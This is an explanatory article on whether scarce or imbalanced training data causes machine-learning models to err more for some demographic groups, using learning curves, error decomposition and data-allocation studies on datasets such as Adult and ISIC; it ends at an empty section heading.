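# Scarce and imbalanced data as a cause of unfair machine learning, and whether more data reduces disparity

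## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Machine learning is a way to build software that makes predictions from patterns in past examples. Banks use it to judge loan applications, and hospitals use it to read scans. These systems often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. One common explanation is that the software learned from too few examples of the groups it serves badly.

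*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed 65 blog posts, reports and other non-academic documents. Of the 231 passages it found about causes of unfairness, 112 cited the data and 48 cited the design of the model. The 112 include complaints about wrong labels and historical prejudice as well as unrepresentative samples, so the count shows how widely people suspect the data, but not how many of them think there is too little of it.

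If there is too little, the obvious remedy is to collect more. Whether that helps depends on what exactly is in short supply.

### Training, testing and scoring by group

A developer starts with records of past cases whose outcomes are known, such as loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. The details in a record (income, age, past debts) are its features, and the outcome is its label. The model is a mathematical rule with adjustable settings. In training, a computer searches for the settings that make the model reproduce the labels from the features with as few mistakes as possible.

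Developers train a model on some of the records and count its mistakes on the rest, because a model that had merely memorised its training records would score perfectly on them and be useless for the next applicant. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split between a training set and a test set as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It also warns that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one. Any measured gap between groups is therefore specific to the test set used.

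An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In *How big data is unfair*, Moritz Hardt (2014) gives the example of a social network that classifies user names as real or fake. If its software is wrong 5% of the time, the errors might be spread evenly across all users. But if ethnic-minority names make up a tenth of the total, the software would have the same 5% error rate if it were wrong about half of those names, which is no better than chance, and right about all the others.

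A group is any set of people or examples that share an attribute, such as sex, skin type, dialect or country. A disparity is the difference between groups in a stated measure of performance, so finding one requires separate scores for each group. Its size can depend heavily on the measure. Suppose a cancer screening model is tested on two groups of 1,000 people, with 20 cancers in each group. The model misses 2 cancers in one group and 10 in the other, with equally many false alarms in both. The difference in error rate is 0.8 percentage points. The difference in the true positive rate, the share of real cancers that the model finds, is 40 points (90% against 50%). Researchers call this second difference the equal opportunity gap. When there are many groups, they often report worst-group accuracy instead, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

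### The argument from sample size

Hardt was writing against the belief that an algorithm must be neutral because it consists of equations. Part of the essay deals with prejudice in the records. In the argument about sample size, Hardt claims that models could be unfair even with unbiased training data.

The claim starts from the premise that, for a fixed set of features, a model generally predicts better with more training examples and worse with fewer. A plot of error against the number of examples, called a learning curve, normally slopes downwards. This is hard to dispute, but it establishes only the direction of the effect. The size of the effect depends on how steep the curve still is at the number of examples a group has.

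The next claim is that there is, by definition, always proportionately less data about minorities. This is true if the developer draws records at random from the population. The *Introduction* to a textbook that Hardt later wrote with Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan states this condition and adds that minorities are even scarcer in many real sources, such as the technology industry's workforce, than in the population. The claim can be false if a collector deliberately seeks out minority records. Data can also be scarce for people who are not a minority in the population, such as women in the files of an employer that has mostly hired men.

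The third premise is that what the model learns from the majority does not carry over to the minority. Hardt concedes that extra examples from either group may help both if the two form one homogeneous population. The transfer can fail, for example, when a model judges whether user names are real. Many white Americans share a few common names, so a unique name among them looks fake, but unique names are normal in a culture where names are far more diverse. Uniqueness is then evidence for opposite conclusions in the two cultures, and a model that has seen mostly the first will misjudge names from the second.

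These premises imply that models of minorities tend to be worse. Hardt also thought the problem was hard to correct, because anyone who found a way to get a better model from less data would apply it to the majority too. This last step is weaker than the rest, since a method that needs fewer examples might help both groups but help the smaller one more, because the larger one has less left to gain. The step is also not an argument against collecting more minority records.

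Lawyers as well as computer scientists have asked why the records are missing. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) examined how data mining can discriminate without anyone intending it. They explained this in plain terms to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in the *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). An employer's files may hold few examples of successful workers from some group because the employer discriminated against its members, because recruiters ignored their communities, or because they had less access to the technology that generates the records. Barocas and Selbst worried most about cases where the traits that predict success differ between groups, which is also Hardt's condition. If older employees who excel have different credentials from the far more numerous younger ones, the software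 is unlikely to learn to value those credentials as much.

Jonas Lerman's *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013) had already described who is missing from large datasets. It contrasted two imaginary people. A well-off woman in Manhattan produces data all day through her smartphone, credit cards, loyalty cards and the toll transponder in her car. A man in Camden, New Jersey, produces almost none, because he earns cash at a restaurant, owns no phone or computer and pays his bus fare in notes and coins. Lerman argued that such omissions are systematic, so a dataset that leaves out the man in Camden will keep leaving out people like him however large it grows. Enthusiasts for big data had assumed that errors in a huge dataset would be random and would cancel out.

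### Imbalance, scarcity and rare outcomes

Hardt argues that models will do badly on minorities because minorities supply proportionately less data. But how well a model can learn about a group depends on the number of examples, and a small share of a large dataset can still be a large number. A group that makes up 1% of a dataset contributes ten records if the dataset has 1,000, which is too few for most models to learn much from. If the dataset has ten million, the group contributes 100,000, which is plenty for many tasks.

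Group imbalance means that a group makes up a small proportion of the training data, regardless of how many examples it has. Sample scarcity means that there are too few examples, whatever the proportion. A medical study of 60 patients, half of them women, is balanced by sex but has too few patients of either sex. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* (2012) makes a similar distinction for rare outcomes, using "absolute rarity" only for having too few examples to learn from.

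Class imbalance means that one outcome is much rarer than another, which is a separate problem from a group being underrepresented. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, fraud is the rare class, even if it is equally rare among customers of every background. Much of the technical literature on "imbalanced data" is about rare outcomes, not groups of people. However, *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) reports that some fairness measures look better simply because one outcome is rare. The effect was strongest for measures that compare how often a model's positive or negative predictions are correct, and milder for the equal opportunity gap. If a study changes the mix of groups and the mix of outcomes together, readers therefore cannot tell which change affected the disparity.

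### Four things that "more data" can mean

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, of which 500 come from a group that the model serves badly. If it kept collecting as before until it had 20,000 records, 1,000 would come from the group, which is still 5%. Collecting more of the same mixture reduces scarcity but leaves the imbalance unchanged. It is also an inefficient way to help the group, since the hospital gathers nineteen other records for every one from the group.

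Or the hospital could recruit 500 more patients from the group alone. The group's count again reaches 1,000, but its share rises to about 9.5%. This changes both the count and the allocation, which is each group's share of the training set.

It might instead take the 500 extra records from another hospital. The total would be the same, but the second hospital may use different scanners, treat sicker patients or record diagnoses differently, and the model may learn those differences too.

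The last possibility is to add more features about each patient without adding more patients. Hardt's first premise holds the features fixed, so the argument from sample size does not cover this case. Barocas and Selbst treat a lack of informative features as a separate problem, which they call granularity. For example, employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, but this is a poor indicator of ability for people from groups that seldom attend famous universities. Adding a thousand more applicants to the data would not make it a better one.

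A person's own record can also contain too little data for a model to use. In a proposal, the Hamilton Project (2025), an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, calls this algorithmic exclusion, where a system "lacks enough data on an individual to return an output". A larger training set does not fill the gaps in that person's record.

### What would make scarcity a cause

The claim "lack of data is the root cause of this disparity" is testable only if some result would contradict it. It is most naturally read as a prediction about the effect of adding data. To test it, researchers train a model and measure the gap between groups. They then add records from the badly served group, change nothing else (the features, the way people assign labels, the type of model, the other groups' records), train again, and measure the gap on the same test set. If a shortage of that group's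 data was a cause, the gap shrinks.

Many experiments keep the total size of the training set constant and replace majority records with minority ones. This design is reasonable, but it leaves less data for the majority, so the gap may close partly because the majority's error rate rises. Readers can detect this effect, called levelling down, only if they see each group's error rate separately.

The prediction can fail. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) removed a disadvantaged group's records from the training set instead of adding them, and found that the equal opportunity gap stayed roughly constant, with a statistically significant increase in only two cases.

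Even where the gap shrinks, the size of the change matters. If a disparity of 8 points in error rate falls to 6 once the smaller group has as many records as the larger, scarcity was a cause but not the main one, because three quarters of the disparity remains. That remainder might come from records that are wrong for one group, or from features that predict less well for it. Hardt offered sample size as one reason among several, and Barocas and Selbst divided unintended discrimination into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". The second kind predicts accurately, but from factors closely tied to membership of a protected group, such as the distance between home and workplace in a segregated city. More examples would only make its predictions more accurate. A theoretical paper, *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), argues that small groups are harder to learn accurately and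 that better data cannot, in general, remove every disparity.

Calling a cause the "root" also suggests that it comes first in a chain of causes, which scarce data seldom does. If an employer's files contain few women because the employer did not hire them, the hiring decisions caused the shortage of data. A developer may still be able to fix the model by finding more records, even though the problem did not begin with the shortage.

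### Small groups are also hard to measure

A group that supplies few training examples usually supplies few test examples too, and this blurs the disparity that everyone is trying to explain. Each test case is like a toss of a weighted coin that comes up "wrong" with probability e, the true error rate. Over m independent cases, the measured error rate scatters around e with a standard error of

√(e(1 − e)/m).

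With a true error of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points for 100 test cases and 0.3 points for 10,000. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the truth, so a tester with 100 cases could easily report anything from 4% to 16%. In an example from an Oberlin College teaching handout, a model gets 70 of 100 test cases right, which gives a range of 61% to 79% for its true accuracy.

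Estimates are even less precise for measures that use only part of the group. The true positive rate, for example, is calculated only from real positives. If 10 of the 100 people have the disease and the model's true detection rate is 90%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points, because the small group and the class imbalance together leave only ten people to estimate from.

Because of this noise, common summaries of disparity come out too large on average, as Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. For the variance between groups, the expected measured value equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors. Two groups with an identical true error of 10%, one with 100 test cases and one with 10,000, will on average show a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. If ten groups with that same true error have 100 test cases each,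 the best and worst measured error rates will typically differ by about 9 points.

Large datasets can have this problem too, because testers often divide them into small groups. In the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness research, Lum and colleagues found combinations of race and gender with fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band with only one. Standard estimates showed statistically significant disparities on this dataset, but these were no longer significant after the researchers corrected for upward bias. The groups may still have fared differently, because noisy estimates can mask a real disparity as easily as they can produce a false one. Some testers drop small groups from the analysis, but then nobody checks how the model treats them.

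The formula also omits the variation that comes from training. It describes how much one finished model's measured error would vary across test sets, but a model trained on a different 500 patients would itself be different. A careful experiment therefore repeats the training several times on fresh samples and keeps the small group's test set as large as possible. However, each record used for testing is unavailable for training. Bringing the standard error down to one percentage point at a true error of 10% takes 900 test cases, and the hospital has only 500 records for the group in total.

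## How error changes as a group's sample grows

Knowing each group's exact error is not enough to determine how much of a disparity more data could remove. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed estimating this by dividing each group's error into noise, bias and variance. More examples mainly reduce variance, so their effect on the disparity depends on how much of it comes from variance.

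### Noise, bias and variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor makes with the available features. If ten patients have identical records and eight survive, the best prediction for all ten is survival, which is wrong for two of them. Collecting more patients' records will not reduce this error, because about one in five people with that record will still die. Adding a new feature might reduce it, such as a blood test that separates patients who will die from those who will survive.

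Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error that remains because the type of model cannot represent the real pattern. If the risk of death rises steadily with age among men but is highest among the youngest and oldest women, a model that can only draw a straight line through age will misjudge women no matter how many of them it trains on. The remedy is a more flexible type of model. Chen and colleagues define bias exactly by imagining one model trained on each possible training set of a given size. There is bias in every case where the majority vote of these models differs from the best possible prediction.

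Variance is the error from a single model departing from that vote because of the particular examples it was trained on. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 models of the same type on different samples of COMPAS, a dataset about whether offenders commit further crimes. All 100 models gave the same prediction for one person, but for another the predictions were so evenly split that the result would depend on which model a court used. Training on more examples reduces variance because each example then has less effect on the model. Averaging many models also reduces variance and requires no new data.

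A group's error is the sum of its three terms, so the disparity between group 0 and group 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

Chen and colleagues proved this for the overall error rate, for false positive and false negative rates, and for the mean squared error of numerical predictions. The differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. A group with noisy outcomes and plenty of data may have the same error as a group with predictable outcomes and little data. More data for both would then create a gap.

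For yes-or-no predictions, the terms are weighted averages, and variance can lower the error for some people. If the majority vote is wrong about someone, a model that disagrees with it is right. Extra data that only brings the models into agreement therefore makes the predictions for that person worse.

Unequal noise is the hardest difference to remove. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 20% in one group and 10% in another. The two can have equal error rates only at 20% or above, so equalising them would give the more predictable group at least ten percentage points of avoidable error, which is levelling down. The only alternative is to add features that make the less predictable group easier to predict.

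Developers have more options if they aim to equalise true positive rates, because they can lower the score at which the model predicts a positive for one group and so find more of that group's real positives. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) builds on the result that the most accurate way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group. But if the unconstrained best predictor has unequal true positive rates, moving its cut-offs to equalise them generally produces more mistakes overall.

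### Learning curves and error floors

Chen and colleagues assumed that once a group has enough examples, its error follows the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training examples from the group. The error floor, δ, is the noise plus any bias that would remain with unlimited data. The rest is excess error, which shrinks as n grows. The constant α sets its size and β sets how fast it shrinks.

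For example, if α = 1 and β = 1/2, a group's error is δ + n^(−1/2), and the group needs four times as many examples to halve its excess error above the floor δ. The table shows each group's error, with the majority first, for two sets of floors in a dataset of 9,000 majority examples and 1,000 minority examples.

| Training examples | Errors if both floors are 5% | Gap | Errors if the floors are 10% and 5% | Gap |
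|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 | 6.1% and 8.2% | 2.1 points | 11.1% and 8.2% | 2.9 points |
| 90,000 and 10,000 | 5.3% and 6.0% | 0.7 points | 10.3% and 6.0% | 4.3 points |
| 9,000 and 9,000 | 6.1% and 6.1% | 0 | 11.1% and 6.1% | 5.0 points |

With equal floors, ten times as much data in the same mixture cuts the gap from 2.1 points to 0.7. The minority's excess error is still three times the majority's, because that ratio depends only on the groups' proportions (the square root of nine is three). Whether the disparity has improved therefore depends on the measure. *No-Free-Fairness* argues that groups should be compared by the ratio of their errors, because a small absolute gap can hide disproportionate harm when errors are rare. If both floors were zero, that ratio would stay at 3 however much data the developer collected in the same mixture. Equalising the counts removes the gap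 on either measure and takes 8,000 new records, whereas the tenfold increase takes 90,000.

With an error floor of 10% for the majority and 5% for the minority, the same policies widen the gap, because the minority already has the lower error and its error has further to fall. The gap grows from 2.9 points to 4.3 with ten times the data, and to 5 with equal counts. Neither group's error rises, but a developer who judged the project by the gap alone would call it a failure. With 1,600 majority examples and 178 minority examples, both groups would have an error of 12.5%. An audit at that size would find parity only because the minority's lack of data happened to offset the majority's higher floor.

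If the minority group instead had the 10% error floor, ten times as much data would narrow the gap only from 7.1 percentage points to 5.7, and no amount of data in the same mixture would bring it below 5.

Equal sample sizes produce equal errors only if the groups' error curves are the same. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) identifies one reason the curves may differ even when the groups share a single model. Because the groups' features have different distributions, the same inaccuracy in the model can raise one group's error more than the other's.

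Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, estimated a separate learning curve for each group and used the curves to decide how to spend a data-collection budget. They tested this on the Adult dataset, with people divided into four groups by race and sex. The groups began with equal numbers of examples, but the average difference between a group's loss (a score that penalises confident mistakes most) and the overall loss was 0.103. Dividing 300 new examples equally among the groups cut this to 0.099, and dividing them according to the curves cut it to 0.094, so most of the disparity remained either way.

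### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their theory on three datasets, training models on samples of increasing size and fitting curves to the errors. The Adult dataset has census records of 32,561 people, a third of them women, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The main model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, trained without sex as an input. It failed to identify 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men.

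The gap in this false negative rate between women and men, which is the same size as the equal opportunity gap, fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 people to 10,000. A plausible reason is that small samples contain few high-earning women. Only about a tenth of the women in the dataset earned over $50,000, compared with 30% of the men, so a random sample of 1,000 people contains roughly 33 high-earning women and 200 high-earning men. A sample of 10,000 contains about 330 high-earning women.

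Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates. The model trained on most of the dataset wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women. This gap of 7.8 points is already close to the predicted limit. More records of the same kind might therefore still help high-earning women, but would barely reduce the disparity in false positives.

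The researchers looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps between men and women to find where new features might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the existing features might explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could therefore help.

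The intensive care study used the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital to predict who would die there. White patients made up 71% of the total, but the 832 Hispanic patients had the lowest error. The highest error was among the 3,761 patients recorded as "Other", the second-largest group, so group size alone does not explain the differences. Death rates do not fully explain them either, because Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%) but had very different error rates. Error fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps narrowed.

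Among cancer patients, error ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those classed as "Other", and larger training sets did not reliably reduce it for every group. Chen and colleagues recommended collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead. The advice is sensible, but the range is probably exaggerated, because some groups had few patients and cancer had one of the widest gaps in error between groups among the 50 topics an algorithm found in the notes.

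The book review study comes closest to supporting the idea that scarcity alone causes the disparity. The task was to predict star ratings, from 1 to 5, from the text of 13,244 Goodreads reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women, and a random forest had a mean squared error of 0.358 on these, compared with 0.224 on reviews of books by men. The fitted error floors for the two groups were almost identical, which suggested that noise had little to do with the gap. The researchers then kept the number of training reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from about a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The researchers concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove the disparity completely.

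The claim about collecting new reviews of women's books is a projection from this experiment. Only about 1,939 such reviews were available for training, and the original random forest had already been trained on roughly that many. So at equal numbers, the new model had no extra reviews of women's books. It had far fewer reviews of men's books, and it was a linear regression instead of a random forest. Either change could explain why it did so much better on women's books. The rise from a tenth to parity does show that the existing reviews of women's books were useful.

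### How uncertain the floors are

The case for or against collecting more data often depends on the error floor, δ, which nobody observes. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that δ is hard to estimate because, at practical sample sizes, the part of the error that shrinks with more data tends to dominate. They demonstrated the problem by extrapolating from different sample sizes in a simulation where they knew the true noise.

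Two error curves can nearly match on small samples but differ widely on larger ones. For example, one curve has a floor of 5% and follows 0.05 + n^(−1/2). Another has no floor and a much smaller β, about 0.13, chosen so that the curves agree at 1,000 and 10,000 examples. At 3,000 examples they give errors of 6.8% and 7.0%, a difference that a test set of 10,000 cases could easily miss. At a million examples they give 5.1% and 3.2%. A developer with 10,000 records could not tell whether the group's error will level off soon or keep falling.

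The error floors for the book reviews were 0.0011 squared stars for men and 0.0013 for women. Taken literally, these floors mean that a model with unlimited data could predict ratings from text with a typical error of about 0.03 of a star. That is hard to believe, because people who write much the same review can give different numbers of stars. The similarity of the two floors is therefore weak evidence that the noise is equal for men and women.

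Direct estimates of noise can also contradict each other. On Adult, one method checks how often the most similar people fall on opposite sides of the $50,000 income line. It gave a lowest achievable error of 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another method, based on a statistical distance between high and low earners, gave no more than 4% for men. All the methods that Chen and colleagues tried gave higher estimates for men than for women, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size.

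Noise would be easy to calculate if each record included the true probability p of a positive outcome. The best predictor would be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, and the noise would be the average of that smaller value over the group. In November 2026, Sharma and colleagues extended this method to estimate the lowest error possible under a fairness constraint. For a set of images, they approximated the probabilities by averaging the labels that several people gave each image. But the Adult dataset records only one income bracket per person, so they had to train a model to estimate the probabilities, and any error in that model can carry over into the lowest-error estimate.

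The shape of the curve is a further assumption. Chen and colleagues found that it fitted their data well and cited earlier studies of several types of model. But *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of such studies, called it premature to conclude that even large neural networks follow this kind of curve, because exponential shapes could fit too. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested the weaker assumption that error falls steadily with diminishing returns. About 14% of their curves violated it, and in some cases more data made the model worse without any recovery within the range they tested. The types of model that Chen and colleagues used for income and intensive care violated it much less often, in 1.5% of curves for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, compared with 27.9% for a simple neural network. These curves were for whole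 datasets, however, and a small group's curve is noisier. When Tae and Whang started with 30 examples per group, the estimated curves were unreliable, though their tool still did better than dividing the budget equally.

Variance is easier to estimate than noise, because a developer can retrain the model many times on resampled data. Cooper and colleagues did this for several standard fairness datasets. They combined the models' predictions and declined to predict when the models disagreed too much. In almost every case the groups' error rates came out close to equal, without any new data. The Adult dataset was one of two exceptions, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' estimate that some of its disparity would remain even with unlimited data. However, someone still has to decide the hardest cases, which the method sets aside, and the results leave out any disparity in those decisions.

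In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated disparity inherent in the data distribution from disparity caused by choices made in developing the model. They found that the best existing fairness methods were already effective against the second kind on standard tabular datasets. The disparity that remains on such datasets mostly comes from the data distribution, and adding more rows with the same columns would not remove it.

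### Objections to the theory

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen and colleagues call any gap in error between groups "discrimination". One referee, whose report appears on the paper's NeurIPS page, considered this the paper's biggest weakness. A model that predicts who will become a National Football League quarterback, for example, will make more mistakes about men than about women simply because no woman has ever been one. Chen and colleagues replied that they meant fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, where people may well consider unequal errors unfair. The referee agreed that such gaps might be discriminatory but wanted more careful language.

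The same effect occurs in the income data. A rule that predicted a low income for everybody would misclassify 30% of the men and 10% of the women. This 20-point gap in error rate appears to favour women, even though the rule never identifies a high-earning woman. Part of the difference in noise between men and women may reflect how many of each earn over $50,000. That part would not mean that the census asked men too few questions, and a search for better features could fail to reduce it. The referee also doubted that the method would have much practical impact, since many developers already have plenty of examples but no good way to get more informative features.

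The theory also assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in them. If a hospital misses a disease more often in one group, that group's learning curve measures how well the model reproduces the hospital's diagnoses, including the missed ones. Measured error can then fall to a low level while the model gets better at repeating the hospital's mistakes.

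Finally, in the formula, a group's error depends only on the number of examples from that group. But Chen and colleagues trained one model on both groups, because in preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error for both. Neither model could learn from the other group's records.

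## How groups share one model

When two groups share a model, each group's records affect the predictions for the other. This can help a small group, because the model has few records from that group to learn from. It can also hurt the small group if the patterns in the larger group's records don't hold for it.

### Why the majority dominates

Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine predicting students' success at college from school data, including scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Students in the majority hire tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score. Students in the minority do not, so a minority student is probably stronger than a majority student with the same score.

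Training minimizes the average error over all the records. If no single rule fits both groups, the rule with the lowest average error is one that fits the majority, because most of the records are theirs. Suppose that among students with a score of 1,200, the average college grade is 3.0 for the majority and 3.4 for the minority, and that the minority makes up a tenth of the records. A model that does not use group membership must make the same prediction for all of these students. The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is their overall average, 3.04, which is 0.04 too high for the majority and 0.36 too low for the minority.

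Chouldechova and Roth say that collecting more data can partly relieve the problem, but it matters which data. Ten times as many records in the same mixture would leave the prediction at 3.04, because the error is statistical bias, not variance. Equal numbers from each group would move the prediction to 3.2, which is wrong by 0.2 for both groups. The disparity would vanish, but the majority's error would be five times as large, so much of the reduction in disparity would come from making predictions worse for the majority. Adding group membership as a feature would remove both errors without any new records.

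### What separate models gain and lose

Giving a model group membership as an input does not always let it predict well for both groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case in which one feature predicts the outcome perfectly in both groups but in opposite directions, much like Hardt's unusual user names. A linear model given this feature and group membership multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Because it has only one weight for the feature, it cannot do better than a coin toss on both groups at once.

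One solution is to train a separate model for each group, which Dwork and colleagues call decoupling. They proved that for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, the best shared model can have an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than the best pair of separate models. A decision tree of unlimited size avoids this problem because it can first split people by group and then apply different rules to each.

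The drawback of separate models is that a small group's model has only that group's records to learn from. As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues proposed training each group's model on everyone's records but giving outsiders' records less weight. The best weight depends on how many records the group has and how differently a change of rule affects the groups' error rates. Suppose there are a million candidate rules, and switching between any two of them changes the groups' error rates by amounts that differ by at most 10 percentage points. At 95% confidence, their formula gives outsiders' records zero weight once the group has about 3,500 records of its own. If the difference is at most 5 points, the threshold rises to about 14,000. These figures come from worst-case bounds, so they are only a rough guide.

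The researchers tested the compromise on more than 40 public datasets, using an arbitrary two-valued feature in place of a real demographic group. It reduced error on many datasets and increased it on far fewer. But on several datasets, a shared model did significantly better than separate models trained only on their own group's records, as in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Decoupling also has practical limits. Dwork and colleagues warn that some jurisdictions forbid different rules for different groups in decisions such as hiring, and that a person's group may be hidden or ambiguous.

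### A group's own records and everyone else's

In a shared model, a group's error depends both on how many records the group has and on how many there are in total. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed the formula

error ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ,

where n_g is the number of training records from the group and n is the number from all groups together. The first term shrinks only when the group's own count grows, while the second shrinks whoever the new records come from. The constants σ² and τ² set the sizes of these terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink. The last term, δ, is the error floor. Chen and colleagues' curve has no middle term.

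The college example shows where the first two terms come from. Suppose tutoring adds the same number of points to every majority student's score. A graph of college grades against scores would show two parallel lines, with the minority's line higher. The lines have the same slope, so a model can estimate it from all the students. But the model can estimate the height of each group's line, called the intercept, only from that group's own students.

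Rolf and colleagues worked out the expected squared error for a linear model of this kind, with shared slopes for d features and a separate intercept for each group. When there are many more records than features, it is approximately

v(1 + 1/n_g + d/n),

where v is the variance of the noise. The 1 stands for the noise itself. Estimating an intercept is much like taking an average over the group's n_g records, and the variance of such an average is v/n_g. Estimating the slopes from all n records adds about v/n for each feature.

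With 20 features and 10,000 records, of which 1,000 come from the minority, the shared model's error on the minority is only 0.3% above the noise. A separate model for the minority would have to estimate all 20 slopes from those 1,000 records, and its error would be about 2.1% above the noise. Sharing removes about six-sevenths of the excess. This benefit depends on the slopes being the same in both groups. If they differ, the shared model has an additional error that more data with the same mix of groups cannot remove.

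### The allocation with the lowest overall error

The overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by each group's share of the population, γ. If the total number of records is fixed, the allocation affects only the first term of the formula. At the best allocation, one more record must reduce the overall error by the same amount whichever group it comes from, since otherwise it would pay to swap a record from one group for a record from another. Rolf and colleagues showed that each group's share of the training set should therefore be proportional to

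(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

For a minority making up 10% of the population, with σ equal in both groups, the best share of the training data is 25% if p = 1 and about 19% if p = 0.5. The minority should be over-represented even when the only aim is to minimise overall error.

The reason is diminishing returns. The table shows the first term of the error for a training set of 1,000 records, with p = 1 and σ² = 10.

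| Minority and majority records | Minority | Majority | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 | 10.0 points | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| 250 and 750 | 4.0 points | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 500 and 500 | 2.0 points | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

Replacing 150 majority records with minority ones cuts the minority's error by 6 points and raises the majority's by only 0.2, because the majority already had plenty of records. Using equal numbers of records from each group removes the gap, but the average error across the population rises back to its starting level. So the allocation with the lowest overall error still leaves the minority with a higher error than the majority.

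The majority loses slightly in this example because the total is fixed. If a developer instead adds 150 minority records to the original 1,000, the majority keeps all its records and benefits from the larger total through the middle term of the formula. Over-sampling the minority can then reduce error for both groups.

The result depends on σ being similar in the two groups. If σ² were nine times as large for the majority, the best share for the minority would fall back to 10% when p = 1. The formula also assumes that p is the same for every group. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) points out that Rolf and colleagues assume a developer can sample directly from each group's distribution. Records from a second hospital, for example, may not meet this condition.

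### Tests on five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each divided into two groups. The last column of the table shows which records reduced error most, according to the curves the researchers fitted.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (photographs) | Whether the subject travels by air or land | Animals and vehicles | The group's own |
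| ISIC (skin images) | Whether a lesion is malignant | Patients aged 55 and over, and younger patients | The group's own for older patients, both kinds for younger ones |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | The star rating | History and fantasy books | Both kinds, but more the total |
| Mooc (online courses) | Whether a student earns a certificate | Students with at most secondary education, and the rest | The total |
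| Adult (census records) | Whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women and men | The total |

In the first experiment they kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%, repeating the training ten times. On CIFAR-4, where they counted animals as 10% of the population, overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% of the training set or more than 80%. On ISIC it rose sharply when older patients made up less than 20%. The other three datasets were less sensitive.

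Between the extreme allocations, overall error barely changed on any of the five datasets, but the errors of individual groups could still change considerably. A developer who looks only at overall error may therefore see no reason to prefer one allocation to another, even though the choice matters a great deal to one of the groups. The developer can also often reduce error for the worse-served group while raising overall error only slightly.

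A theoretical result from November 2026 also suggests that exact balance is seldom essential. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised linear model for 117,649 ways of dividing a training set among four groups. Equal shares gave 92.1% accuracy on average across the groups, but a tenth of the allocations reached about 91.8% or more, and some of these were substantially imbalanced. In experiments with images and text, several allocations also did about as well as equal shares.

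The fitted curves differed greatly between datasets. For animals in CIFAR-4, p was 0.47, so ten times as many animal photographs would cut the first term by about two-thirds. For women in the Adult dataset, p was 0.018, so ten times as many women's records, with the total unchanged, would cut the first term by only about 4%. This suggests that a shortage of women's records was not the main source of women's errors on that task.

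The individual fitted values are much less certain than the broad pattern, because a term that shrinks slowly is hard to distinguish from an error floor. The estimated floor for women was practically zero, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Rolf and colleagues caution against taking the fitted values literally.

The formula can also fail altogether, because its middle term implies that adding records from any group never makes predictions worse. The full collection of skin images included a large study called SONIC, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and contained only benign lesions. Leaving it out improved predictions for patients from the other studies, raising the probability that the model scored a malignant lesion higher than a benign one from 89.0% to 90.5%.

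### Choosing an allocation from a pilot sample

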